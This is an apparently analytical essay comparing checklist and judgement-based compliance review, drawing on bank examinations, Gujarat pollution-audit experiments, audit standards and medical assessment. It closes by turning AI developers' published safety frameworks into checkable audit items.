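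The formula assumes that the examiner draws the files at random from a complete list. If the firm chooses the files, or if the worst ones are missing from the list, a clean sample shows very little. The formula also assumes that the examiner recognizes every exception. If 5% of files contain exceptions and the examiner notices only four in five of them, a sample of 59 files will appear clean about 9% of the time, nearly double the intended risk.

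The formula also assumes that there are many more files than the examiner samples. This assumption is fairly harmless, because the formula is too cautious when there are fewer files. If a bank has only 100 files and 5 are faulty, a sample of 59 misses all 5 about 1% of the time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the result describes only the average across all files. Suppose one branch handles 2% of a bank's files and gets them all wrong. A random sample of 59 would include none of that branch's files about 30% of the time. This is a good reason to sample each branch or product separately. The CFPB has its examiners check whether a bank's own compliance testing covers all product types and decision centres.

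The agencies' procedures for savings and privacy do not use the formula. The CFPB leaves sample size to the examiner's judgement and says to keep increasing it until the examiner is confident that the sample covers all the relevant activities. The FDIC wants privacy samples to include a range of outside companies but emphasize the riskier ones. A sample like this is more likely to turn up a problem than a random one of the same size, if the examiner is right about where the risk is. But the examiner cannot use it to estimate how common the problem is across the bank.

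When an event happens a few times a year, such as an AI developer's decision to release a major model, an auditor can look at every instance instead of sampling.

### What fixed questions secure

The advantages of a checklist come from settling the questions before anyone looks at the firm.

The most basic advantage of a checklist is coverage. Without one, most examiners would probably concentrate on the parts of a regulation they know best or find most interesting. The CFPB's savings procedures contain 52 numbered steps for testing transactions, which go through the regulation from general disclosures to overdrafts. The checklist in the CFPB's (2013) electronic-transfer procedures follows the order of the regulation it covers, so anyone with both documents can check whether the checklist omits any requirements.

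An unanswered item also shows that the examiner skipped something, whereas a gap in a written opinion is much harder to notice. The OCC gives up part of this benefit by telling examiners to complete only the sections of its worksheet that they need, and to keep those sections in the workpapers. This is sensible for a narrow review, but a later reader would need the scope summary to know whether an examiner left out a section deliberately.

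Fixed questions also make examiners easier to compare. If two people answer the same 50 items about the same bank and disagree on 6, a supervisor can look at those 6 and find out why. Disagreements between two essays are much harder to locate. The comparison can extend across agencies because the CFPB's savings checklist reflects procedures approved by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of US regulators. Agreement does not show that both examiners are right, since they may be making the same mistake.

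A firm has less room to argue about a finding when the question is exact. A bank manager can dispute whether staff training is "appropriate", but not that the bank gave 20 days' notice if its letter went out on 12 March and the change took effect on 1 April. Argument then shifts to definitions, as it did when Anthropic described its own three-month evaluation interval as ambiguous. That is an improvement because the regulator can settle a definition once for everyone.

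Finally, a regulator can count yes/no answers, such as how many banks sent notices late this year, and compare the count with last year's. The count is most useful for a single item, because a total over the whole checklist gives a wrongly rounded interest rate the same weight as a misleading advertisement, and a bank could raise its score by fixing only the rounding.

### How a firm can pass and still fail

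A control can exist in the right form without serving its purpose. The OCC's list of useful controls includes a rule that bank employees in sensitive positions be away for two consecutive weeks each year. Many frauds need constant attention, so they may come to light while someone else does the work. An examiner can check leave records and tick "yes". But if the employee's work waits for two weeks, or the employee keeps logging in from home, the bank has followed the rule and gained almost nothing. A better item would cover who did the work during the absence. Whoever writes that item has to understand the rule's purpose, and there will usually be another way to satisfy it without exposing fraud.

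Checklists also miss risks that nobody has listed. An item based on a regulation can only cover what the regulation covers, and it can go out of date when the law changes. In December 2015, Congress exempted many financial firms from sending annual privacy notices, but the CFPB did not revise its procedures until 28 October 2016 (CFPB, *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information*, 2016). In the meantime, an examiner who followed the old procedures literally could have criticized a firm for something legal. A new danger would be worse, because no item would prompt the examiner to look for it.

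Firms can also manage their answers to stay within a limit. Regulation DD treats a stated annual yield as accurate if it is within 0.05 percentage points of the correct figure. A bank that overstated every yield by 0.04 points would pass this item in every file. Anyone who compared the errors across files would easily see the pattern, since honest mistakes should go in both directions, but the item does not require that comparison.

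### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In that example, the bank's figures at least comply with the rule. An experiment in Gujarat, in western India, shows what can happen when the auditor has a reason to report a false figure.

A court had ordered private audits of industrial pollution in the state, in addition to the regulator's own inspections. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported the readings, which the regulator could compare with legal limits. Whether a reading is below the limit is among the most objective items a checklist could include.

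Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and published their results in 2013. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie, which supported the work, describes it as the first randomized trial of an environmental regulation. The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group of 240 plants, each plant went on choosing and paying its own auditor. The other 233 got a new system with several changes:

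- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old system systematically under-reported pollution, and tended to report readings just below the limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors' reports matched the independent rechecks much more closely and showed many more plants over the limit. False reports of compliance were 80% lower than under the old system, according to 3ie. Plants in the new system also reduced their emissions.

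Auditors in both groups answered the same precise questions, but they gave false answers when the plants they were auditing could choose and pay them. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment cannot show which change helped most. It does show that a precise item offers little protection if the auditor depends on the firm. The same concern applies to compliance reviews that AI developers commission themselves.

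This also lends some support to checklists. The researchers could detect the false reports because a second team could measure the same thing and compare the numbers. If the auditors had only given opinions on whether a plant managed its pollution responsibly, a dishonest opinion would have been much harder to tell from a lenient one.

In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for the whole scheme. In 2018 India's National Clean Air Programme encouraged other states to do the same. But conditions in Gujarat were unusually favourable. 3ie notes that industry and the auditors already agreed that the old system was not working.

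### Why the US audit regulator replaced AS 2

Detailed requirements created a different problem for auditors of company accounts because they were costly to follow. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and required auditors to report on those controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors. In 2004 the board issued Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), which set out how auditors should report on the controls.

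AS 2 was a long and detailed standard, not a yes/no checklist, but many auditors applied it mechanically. They tested large numbers of controls, including ones whose failure could hardly have affected the accounts. In May 2005, the board issued guidance urging auditors to fit their plans to each client's risks instead of relying on standardized checklists. Two years later it replaced AS 2 with AS 5.

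Under AS 5, an auditor begins with the financial statements and company-wide controls, then works down to the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible and tests the controls that matter for those accounts. Riskier controls need more evidence. The board also dropped a requirement to test controls over a "large portion" of a company's operations, so an auditor of a firm with many sites now chooses which sites to test based on their risk. It also stopped requiring auditors to evaluate how managers reached their own assessment.

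The board said that audits under AS 2 had brought real benefits, including better financial reporting, but had cost more than expected and sometimes involved more work than an effective audit needed. The change is therefore good evidence that exhaustive testing is expensive, but much weaker evidence that it fails to find problems. AS 5 auditors still test individual controls and record whether they work, but they first use judgement to decide which controls to test. This carries the same risk that OCC examiners take now that they no longer routinely test community banks' files.

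## Judgement-based review: how a conclusion is reached and what it can establish

An auditor working under AS 5 uses judgement to choose which controls to test, but each test has a fairly definite result. When CFPB examiners review a firm's compliance management system, the result is also a judgement. They rate the system strong, satisfactory, deficient, seriously deficient or critically deficient, and they cannot reach that rating by counting passed items.

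The examiners' work is still quite structured. The CFPB sets out 88 numbered procedures in the four modules where examiners gather evidence. Most require them to read or find out something, such as who is responsible for compliance, and six require a preliminary conclusion on the five-step scale. So the bureau controls what examiners look at much more tightly than what they conclude.

### How examiners assess each part

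For the module on the board and management, examiners read board minutes and the papers sent to directors, looking for discussion of compliance. They check whether the chief compliance officer is independent of the business units and can reach the board directly, how far compliance staff take part in developing new products, and whether managers kept the promises they made after earlier examinations. A firm could easily arrange for its minutes to mention compliance at every meeting, so the examiner has to judge whether directors asked real questions and what happened as a result.

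The compliance programme module covers policies, training, monitoring and audit, and complaints. Examiners check the policies for outdated content and for the names of unrelated companies, which suggest the firm copied the text. They compare the training staff received with what the firm had planned, and look at what the firm did about units where too few people completed it.

Monitoring is the firm's frequent, informal checking of its own work, which the business units may do themselves. Audit is less frequent and more formal, and the auditors should be independent of the people they check. Examiners read the audit reports and, for risky areas such as fair lending, the working papers behind a sample of audits. If the firm sets sales quotas, they check whether its monitoring covers things like sudden jumps in one employee's sales, or complaints about accounts customers never asked for.

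The examiner checks whether the firm answers complaints promptly and looks for their cause. The CFPB contrasts a coding error that makes figures wrong across a whole portfolio with repeated typing mistakes that nobody was monitoring. Customers might describe both problems in the same words, but each would need a different fix.

In the module on service providers, examiners read the firm's contracts with outside companies and find out how it vets and monitors those companies. A firm can outsource the work but remains responsible for obeying the law. If examiners conclude that the firm oversees its providers poorly, this can also lower their view of its board and compliance programme.

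If examiners find violations, they consider the root cause, the severity of the harm, how long the violations lasted and how widespread they were. They trace each violation to the weakness that allowed it, then revise their earlier conclusion about that part of the system. For example, an examiner who called the training satisfactory after reading the course materials might then find staff making the mistakes the course warns against. The bureau reminds examiners that some violations do not indicate any weakness in the system.

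This revision is an important difference from a checklist, where a "yes" on an item about training materials stays a "yes" whatever the reviewer later finds in the files.

### From findings to a rating

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US regulators, defines the five levels of the consumer compliance rating in its *Uniform Interagency Consumer Compliance Rating System* (2016), which has been in use since March 2017.

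| Rating | State of the compliance management system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, and the firm acts to prevent violations and harm |
| 2 | Satisfactory at managing risk and at substantially limiting violations and harm |
| 3 | Deficient at managing risk and at limiting violations and harm |
| 4 | Seriously deficient, with fundamental and persistent weaknesses |
| 5 | Critically deficient, with crucial parts missing and managers unwilling or unable to put things right |

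Examiners consider twelve factors. Four concern the board and management: oversight and commitment, handling of change, understanding of risk, and finding and correcting the firm's own problems. Another four are the parts of the compliance programme, and the last four are the root cause, severity, duration and pervasiveness of any violations. The FFIEC describes every level for each factor. Compliance training, for instance, is "comprehensive, timely, and specifically tailored" at level 1 and "critically absent" at level 5.

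Examiners do not score the factors separately or average them. When the FFIEC consulted on the system, one commenter asked for a numerical weight for each category, but the agencies refused because the importance of a factor varies from firm to firm. Another wanted violations and harm to count most, arguing that the system exists to prevent them. The agencies answered that violations are evidence of past failures, while the other two categories indicate how well the firm will prevent future ones.

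A third commenter called the distinctions between levels subjective. The agencies replied that their adjectives were clear enough, but their reply is only partly convincing. A violation has a "limited" impact on consumers at level 2 and a "considerable" one at level 3, and the definitions contain no criterion examiners could use to distinguish the two.

According to the National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026), the FDIC will start basing consumer compliance ratings primarily on violations and how effectively the bank deals with them in January 2027. It will also treat a violation as high-severity only if the bank owes customers more than $50,000 in total, up from $10,000.

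### Two lenders with identical answers

Suppose examiners use the same checklist at two lenders and get the same answers. Both lenders get a "yes" for having a written policy on fees, training their staff, monitoring their own work and keeping a complaints log. Both also get one "no", because at each lender, in a sample of 60 mortgage files from the past two years, 3 borrowers paid $40 more than the disclosed fee, which the law did not allow.

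Lender A is a small bank that lends mainly to businesses and made only 1,000 mortgages in those two years. A software update caused the error, and the bank's own monitoring caught it after five weeks. By then, 50 borrowers had overpaid a total of $2,000. The bank refunded them all and now tests updates before installing them.

Lender B makes only mortgages, and it made 180,000 over the same period. Its error also came from a software update, but it affected only one type of loan and lasted the whole two years. 9,000 borrowers overpaid by a total of $360,000. Several hundred complained, and staff refunded each of them without asking why the error kept happening. A year ago the compliance officer, who reports to the head of sales, told senior managers about the error, and they postponed the repair.

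Both lenders have an error rate of 5%, so an examiner should expect 3 exceptions in 60 files from either, and the rating depends on other facts.

| Factor | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | One untested update, with the process since fixed | Untested updates, and managers who did not act on a warning |
| Severity | $40 per borrower | $40 per borrower |
| Duration | Five weeks | Two years |
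| Pervasiveness | 50 borrowers | 9,000 borrowers |
| Finding and correcting problems | Found by the bank, everyone refunded | Known for a year, only complainants refunded |
| Oversight | Monitoring led to prompt action | Compliance officer reports to sales |
| Importance of the product | Minor | The whole business |

Lender A would probably get a 2. The FFIEC allows a 1 or 2 despite violations if they had limited impact and the firm found and resolved them promptly. Lender B should get a 3 at best, and a 4 would be defensible because the FFIEC is most concerned about violations that managers knew about and did not fix. Two competent examiners could disagree about whether Lender B should get a 3 or a 4.

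The harm to each borrower does not distinguish the lenders. The FFIEC defines severity by the type of harm and counts the number of people affected under pervasiveness. The FDIC's new threshold for high severity uses total repayments instead, so Lender B's violation would be high-severity and Lender A's would not.

A longer checklist could also have separated the lenders by including items on how long the error lasted, who found it, and whether the compliance officer reports to sales. An agency that often saw this pattern should add them. But someone would still have to decide how much each answer matters and whether the managers had a good reason to postpone the repair, such as fixing a worse fault first.

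### What a reviewer can find out by using judgement

Judgement is most clearly useful for deciding whether a control suits the risk. For example, the FFIEC says that serious gaps in a mortgage department's policies or audits matter much more at a mortgage lender than at a bank that makes a few mortgages as a favour to customers. The CFPB accepts that a small, simple, low-risk firm may have monitoring or audit but not both. A firm with only monitoring would get a "no" on a checklist item for having an audit function, though the arrangement might be sensible.

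Finding a root cause also requires judgement, because the examiner has to compare explanations. At Lender B, the faulty software explains why borrowers overpaid, but not why they kept overpaying for a year after the warning. An examiner who stopped at the software would recommend a repair and leave the reporting line to sales unchanged.

It is hard to tell whether managers question their own decisions. A firm can have a risk committee, an independent auditor and a compliance officer with access to the board, and still ignore all of them. The best evidence is usually what happened when somebody brought managers bad news. An examiner can follow such a case through emails, minutes and interviews, but there may be few in the review period, and the people involved know what the examiner hopes to hear.

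Finally, a reviewer can raise a risk that nobody listed. CFPB examiners consider whether managers recognize emerging risks in their products, and an examiner who finds something odd can pursue it. But this depends heavily on the examiner, who may never have seen the danger before either.

### CAMELS and the weight of management

Examiners who assess a bank's financial safety use another rating, called CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They rate each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The FFIEC created the system in 1979 and added sensitivity to market risk in 1996.

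Examiners can start from a number, such as the ratio of capital to assets, for most components but not for management. Even so, when the agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found that management had the most influence on the composite (FFIEC, Federal Register, 2026). Under the framework, examiners are to give management "special consideration". The finding may partly reflect overlap, because the management rating is based in part on the bank's overall performance, which the other components also measure.

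In that notice, published in May, the FFIEC proposed to drop the special consideration. Examiners would generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it resulted in material financial risk. They would also stop rating how responsive managers are to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. That would be a loss, because how a bank responds to criticism is some of the most direct evidence of whether its managers correct themselves.

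The proposal would also restrict when examiners can consider unlisted risks. Under the current framework, each component rating rests on a set of listed factors but is "not limited to" them. Under the proposal, examiners could add a factor only because of exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices, and only if it was critical to the assessment. They would also have to record their reasons, which is a good idea because a bank or a later reviewer could then examine them. The stricter test might discourage an examiner who has a suspicion but can't yet show that it is critical.

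The FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions to the CAMELS rating system on 4 December and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. It said it had kept the basic structure and focused the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's condition. OCC examiners will use the existing system until the OCC adopts changes itself, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

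Some evidence suggests that the existing ratings work. The FFIEC's notice cites research by Correia and others (2025), which found that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. But examiners also see confidential loan files and talk to managers, so their advantage may come from better access as much as from better judgement.

Ratings also affect the banks they describe. The FFIEC cited a 2017 study by Kupiec and others in which downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth, after the researchers tried to control for other factors. If a downgrade makes a bank more cautious, it may prevent a failure that would otherwise have happened, and the rating will then look like a false alarm.

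### State and federal examiners at the same banks

A rating is less useful if it depends on who gives it. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested whether US bank ratings depend on the examiner. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and the law sets the timetable, so neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank.

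Federal examiners were systematically tougher than state examiners. They downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Both used the same CAMELS scale and definitions, so sharing definitions was not enough to make their ratings agree.

The ratings alone do not show which side was right. But the researchers found higher bank failure rates where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests at least some of the leniency was a mistake. They attributed the gap in ratings mainly to differences in how much weight examiners gave local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

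The study is strong evidence that judgement can vary between institutions, but it does not include a checklist for comparison. Two agencies answering yes/no items might also differ, for example in how hard they looked for exceptions. Because the study compares agencies rather than individuals, it cannot show how closely two examiners from the same office would agree.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed the month before. The bank's parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Many of those assets were long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

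Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and it had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. Yet supervisors rated its management as satisfactory until the summer of 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement. They also planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but it failed before they had completed either step.

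The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated how serious the problems were and had not done enough to get the bank to quickly fix the ones they did identify. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. So a judgement can be roughly right but come too late to help, especially if the people making it can always wait for more evidence.

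A fixed checklist item could have helped here. Whether a bank has exceeded its own interest-rate limits is a yes/no question, and this bank had exceeded them several times. If a second breach had automatically required a decision from a senior official, supervisors would have had to act or explain why not. The item would not have shown how dangerous the breaches were, and the bank might have responded by loosening its limits. In 2022 it did change the assumptions in its risk model in a way that made the risk look smaller.

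This is one case, picked because the bank failed, and the review does not show how many banks with a similar list of findings survived. The Federal Reserve was also judging itself with hindsight. Rules had changed as the bank grew, and the run was extraordinarily fast, so it is impossible to say how much the method of supervision was to blame.

### Choosing where to look in Gujarat

An experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board shows what a regulator can gain by choosing its own targets. It ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 plants, including all 473 from the experiment on how auditors are paid. The researchers provided the resources to inspect a randomly chosen half of the plants at least as often as required. They also had the board assign the extra inspections at random rather than choose where to send inspectors.

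Inspections more than doubled, and inspectors cited many more plants for breaking the limits. But the board did not find more plants emitting at least five times the limit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), reported that compliance rose by four percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087). Average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants already close to the limit.

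The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how the board chose plants, so the raw results cannot separate the two effects. To separate them, the researchers built a mathematical model in which the board receives a rough signal of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors accordingly. The published version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), estimated that half of the plants get less than one inspection a year under this system, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Its simulations indicated that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

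The threefold figure is therefore a model estimate, not a measured difference between two groups of plants. It has some support from the fact that the random inspections did not find more extreme polluters. The 2014 version used a different model to estimate a different measure, the cost that an inspection imposes on a plant through penalties and new equipment. The estimate for an average inspection was about $1,340 in the treatment group and $2,650 in the control group, where the board mostly chose its own targets.

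The experiment supports using judgement to decide where to look, which is only part of a substantive review. Once at the plant, inspectors often still took samples for the board to compare with fixed limits.

The board's targeting was successful, but the researchers found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Some random inspections would let the board check its suspicions.

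### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

None of these studies directly compares a checklist with a judgement of the same work, but medical schools have made this comparison many times. An assessor watches a trainee perform a simulated procedure, such as stitching a wound, and fills in both a checklist of particular steps and a global rating of broader qualities, such as how smoothly the trainee works.

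In *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, Ilgen, Ma, Hatala and Cook (2015) reviewed 45 studies that used both checklists and global rating scales. They combined the results where enough studies reported the same measure. On the reliability measures, 1 would mean perfect consistency.

| Measure | Checklist | Global rating |
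|---|---|---|
| Agreement between assessors | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of a trainee's scores across tasks | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Assessors agreed about as well on global ratings as on checklists, contrary to the common belief that fixed questions are much more reliable. Trainees' global ratings were also more consistent across tasks than their checklist scores, perhaps because assessors were measuring general skill rather than memory of particular steps. The two scores had a correlation of 0.76, so a trainee who did well on one usually did well on the other. If the same assessor completed both forms, the first may have influenced the second and inflated the correlation.

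The two methods clearly disagreed in a smaller study, *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges and colleagues, 1999). Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two people acting as patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that they needed fewer questions to reach a diagnosis and so skipped some of the checklist items. Assessors may also have given higher global ratings to people who were visibly older or more confident.

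The medical results probably overstate how well examiners of firms would agree. A medical assessor watches the whole of a short performance, often of a task they have seen many times, while an examiner of a firm sees only a sample of one or two years' work, largely through documents and interviews. Two examiners may not look at the same evidence. The global ratings in these studies were also fairly structured, often with a written description for each score, so their reliability is better evidence for ratings like the FFIEC's, which describe each level, than for a reviewer's free-form opinion.

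## Turning a published safety framework into items that can be checked

Unlike the forms that bank examiners and medical assessors used in the last section, AI developers' safety frameworks were not written for scoring. Someone first has to turn their broad commitments into items a reviewer can observe and score, which Homewood and colleagues call operationalization. They describe three ways to assess compliance, which differ mainly in how much work the company does before the reviewer arrives.

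### Three ways to score a framework

The easiest way to turn a framework into checkable items is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The grade can be pass or fail, or a degree of compliance such as "partially-compliant". The results are easy to follow because they match the published text line by line, but many commitments are open to interpretation. For example, the paper cites a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". Reviewers might disagree about whether a single email to one outside expert is enough.

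A company can instead translate its framework into controls. The company, or a firm it hires, writes down the objective behind each commitment, meaning the outcome that has to hold. It then finds or designs controls for that objective and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and answers yes or no. Staff find controls easier to follow than a vague promise, and a failed control shows the company what to fix. The drawbacks are the cost of the translation, the need to revise it for later reviews, and the danger that rigid controls will slow the company's response to a new risk. Testing only a selection is also risky when there are few controls. If one of five controls is missing and the reviewer tests three at random, there is a 40% chance that the reviewer won't test the missing one.

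The last way is to grade processes on a maturity scale. The company lists the processes it needs to keep its commitments, describes what each would look like at several levels, and sets a target level. If a process reaches its target, the company complies with the commitments that depend on it. This method works for complicated processes and shows which part of each needs improvement. But the scale is expensive to create, the company may have to keep paying for improvements, and reviewers may recommend a better process when a single fix would be enough.

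Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the text as written for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious ones. None of their three packages includes a maturity scale, which companies rarely use to assess compliance.

With controls or a maturity scale, the company or a firm it pays writes the standard that the reviewer will apply. The plants in Gujarat could choose their auditor, but the law set the pollution limit. A developer that writes its own controls can pick ones it already passes, so the reviewer should compare the controls with the original commitment before testing them.

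### Five controls that pass while the safety case fails

Homewood and colleagues give a mock example with five controls for the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after the company releases the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that a model cannot guide a novice through one difficult step in making a biological weapon. Tests before release supported this claim. Four months later, an outside programmer publishes a free tool that lets the model check and correct its own answers, and the model can now guide a novice through the step. The claim is now false, but nobody at the company has noticed.

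| Control in the mock example | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Yes | Both have the role, along with a lot of other work |
| Incident escalation protocol for the on-call engineer | Yes | Nobody has reported an incident, so nobody has used it |
| User feedback triage system for product managers | Yes | Users complain about mistakes and speed, not about getting too much help |
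| Quarterly threat-model review | Yes | The team held its latest review a week before the tool came out |
| Safety case check-in meeting after each release | Yes | The team met a few days after the release |

Every answer is true, but none of the controls requires anyone to repeat the tests behind the claim. A sixth control could require new tests every quarter and whenever an important new tool appears. That would catch this failure, though perhaps late, but not a claim that was wrong from the beginning because the tests were too weak. Homewood and colleagues offer their list only as an illustration, and a real one would probably be longer. Still, someone has to understand the safety case's argument to notice which control is missing.

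The reviewer should therefore grade the objective separately, by checking a few claims from the safety case against current evidence. OCC examiners similarly rate a bank's internal control after completing the questionnaires.

### A maturity scale for forecasting

Homewood and colleagues apply the maturity scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. They adapt the scale from a general one by the Institute of Internal Auditors.

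| Level | What forecasting looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or none |
| 2. Repeatable | A described process and a regular cycle, such as quarterly, with some influence on management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | A fully described process that staff follow consistently, which considers emergent capabilities and is fully integrated into decisions on preparedness |
| 4. Sustained | Regular outside feedback, measures of accuracy, and updates when new information arrives |
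| 5. Optimized | Accuracy to match superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), which a reviewer can recalculate |

Companies often set the target at level 3. Forecast accuracy is not a criterion until level 4, so a developer could comply fully while getting every forecast wrong. Reviewers might also disagree about whether forecasts are "fully integrated" into decisions.

At level 5 the reviewer might recalculate a Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

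The score is not very informative when there are few forecasts. Suppose a developer forecasts a 20% chance that its models will reach each of four thresholds within a year, and 20% is the correct probability for all four. If the models reach none of them, the developer scores 0.04, which looks excellent. If they reach two, it scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Assuming the four are independent, there is a 41% chance of reaching none and an 18% chance of reaching two or more. A reviewer would need many more forecasts to separate skill from luck.

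The forecasts also need probabilities and dates. In an earlier amendment to its share prospectus, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold, but the forecast can't be given a Brier score because it included no probability or specific date.

### Eighteen statements from three developers

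An auditor sorting a developer's real commitments must first decide which document to use. This is simple enough for Anthropic, whose current text is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Google DeepMind's current text is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

OpenAI's commitments are harder to turn into checkable items because they are spread across two documents. The first is the *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI still used it on 1 September to place its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra*. The second is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements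 in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". An auditor would have to check both documents, since OpenAI could keep a promise in one and break a stricter one in the other.

The table below contains eleven statements from Anthropic's policy and one from the opening of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three more are from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post about its current practices, and three from Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page that introduces its framework. An auditor can check whether the statements in OpenAI's post are true today, but they are not strictly commitments, because OpenAI could change the practices without breaking a promise.

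Many statements have several features at once, such as a deadline and a vague adjective. The sorting rule is to put each one in the first group on this list that fits:

1. Optional wording: the developer could decide to do nothing and still be consistent with the statement.
2. Evaluative wording: the answer depends on how good or how large something is, and the developer gives no measure.
3. Numerical threshold: a number other than a date or period, including "all" or "none".
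4. If-then trigger: the developer must act if something happens.
5. Named role or approval.
6. Publication or deadline.

In the quotations, LTBT is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The "Constitutional Classifiers" are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

| Group | Developer | Statement | Evidence that would settle it | Would two competent auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
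| Publication or deadline | Anthropic | "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Publication dates | Yes |
| Publication or deadline | Anthropic | Ask external reviewers to "provide public commentary on our report within 30 days" | Anthropic's request to the reviewers | Yes |
| Role or approval | Anthropic | Policy changes "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | Board minutes, correspondence with the trust | Yes on approval, probably on consultation |
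| Role or approval | Anthropic | "obtain the approval of the LTBT" for its choice of external reviewers | The trust's dated approval | Yes |
| Numerical threshold | Anthropic | Share unredacted Risk Reports with "at least 200" employees | Access records | Yes |
| Numerical threshold | Anthropic | Threshold met if models could replace its researchers at costs "within a factor of 5" | An estimate of what the same work would cost | No |
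| Numerical threshold | OpenAI | Frontier training with "no live internet access" | Network settings, logs, attempts to get out | Mostly, if they agree which models are "frontier" |
| If-then trigger | Anthropic | Conduct an external review "upon the LTBT's request" | The trust's requests and the resulting reviews | Yes |
| If-then trigger | OpenAI | "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage" | Review records, dates when models changed stage | Yes on whether a review took place |
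| Evaluative | Anthropic | Filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | The same attacks tried on old and new filters | Yes, if they agree on the attacks beforehand |
| Evaluative | Anthropic | "appropriate and proportional corrective action" on substantiated reports of noncompliance | Case files | Only in extreme cases |
| Evaluative | Anthropic | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed | Date of the determination, and what staff knew before it | Yes on the 30 days, no on whether the determination was late |
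| Evaluative | OpenAI | "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems" | No particular record | No |
| Evaluative | Google DeepMind | Plans to "ensure severe risks are mitigated when such capability levels are attained" | The plans, and tests of the safeguards | Yes on whether plans exist, no on whether they are enough |
| Evaluative | Google DeepMind | "protocols to detect the attainment of such capability levels" | The protocols, and trials on models with known abilities | Yes on whether they exist, less on whether they work |
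| Optional | Anthropic | "we may provide public notice" of serious noncompliance | None needed | Yes, because Anthropic cannot break it |
| Optional | OpenAI | Decisions "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" | None needed | Yes, for the same reason |
| Optional | Google DeepMind | "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties" | Legal requirements, records of outside involvement | Yes on "required", no on "appropriate" |

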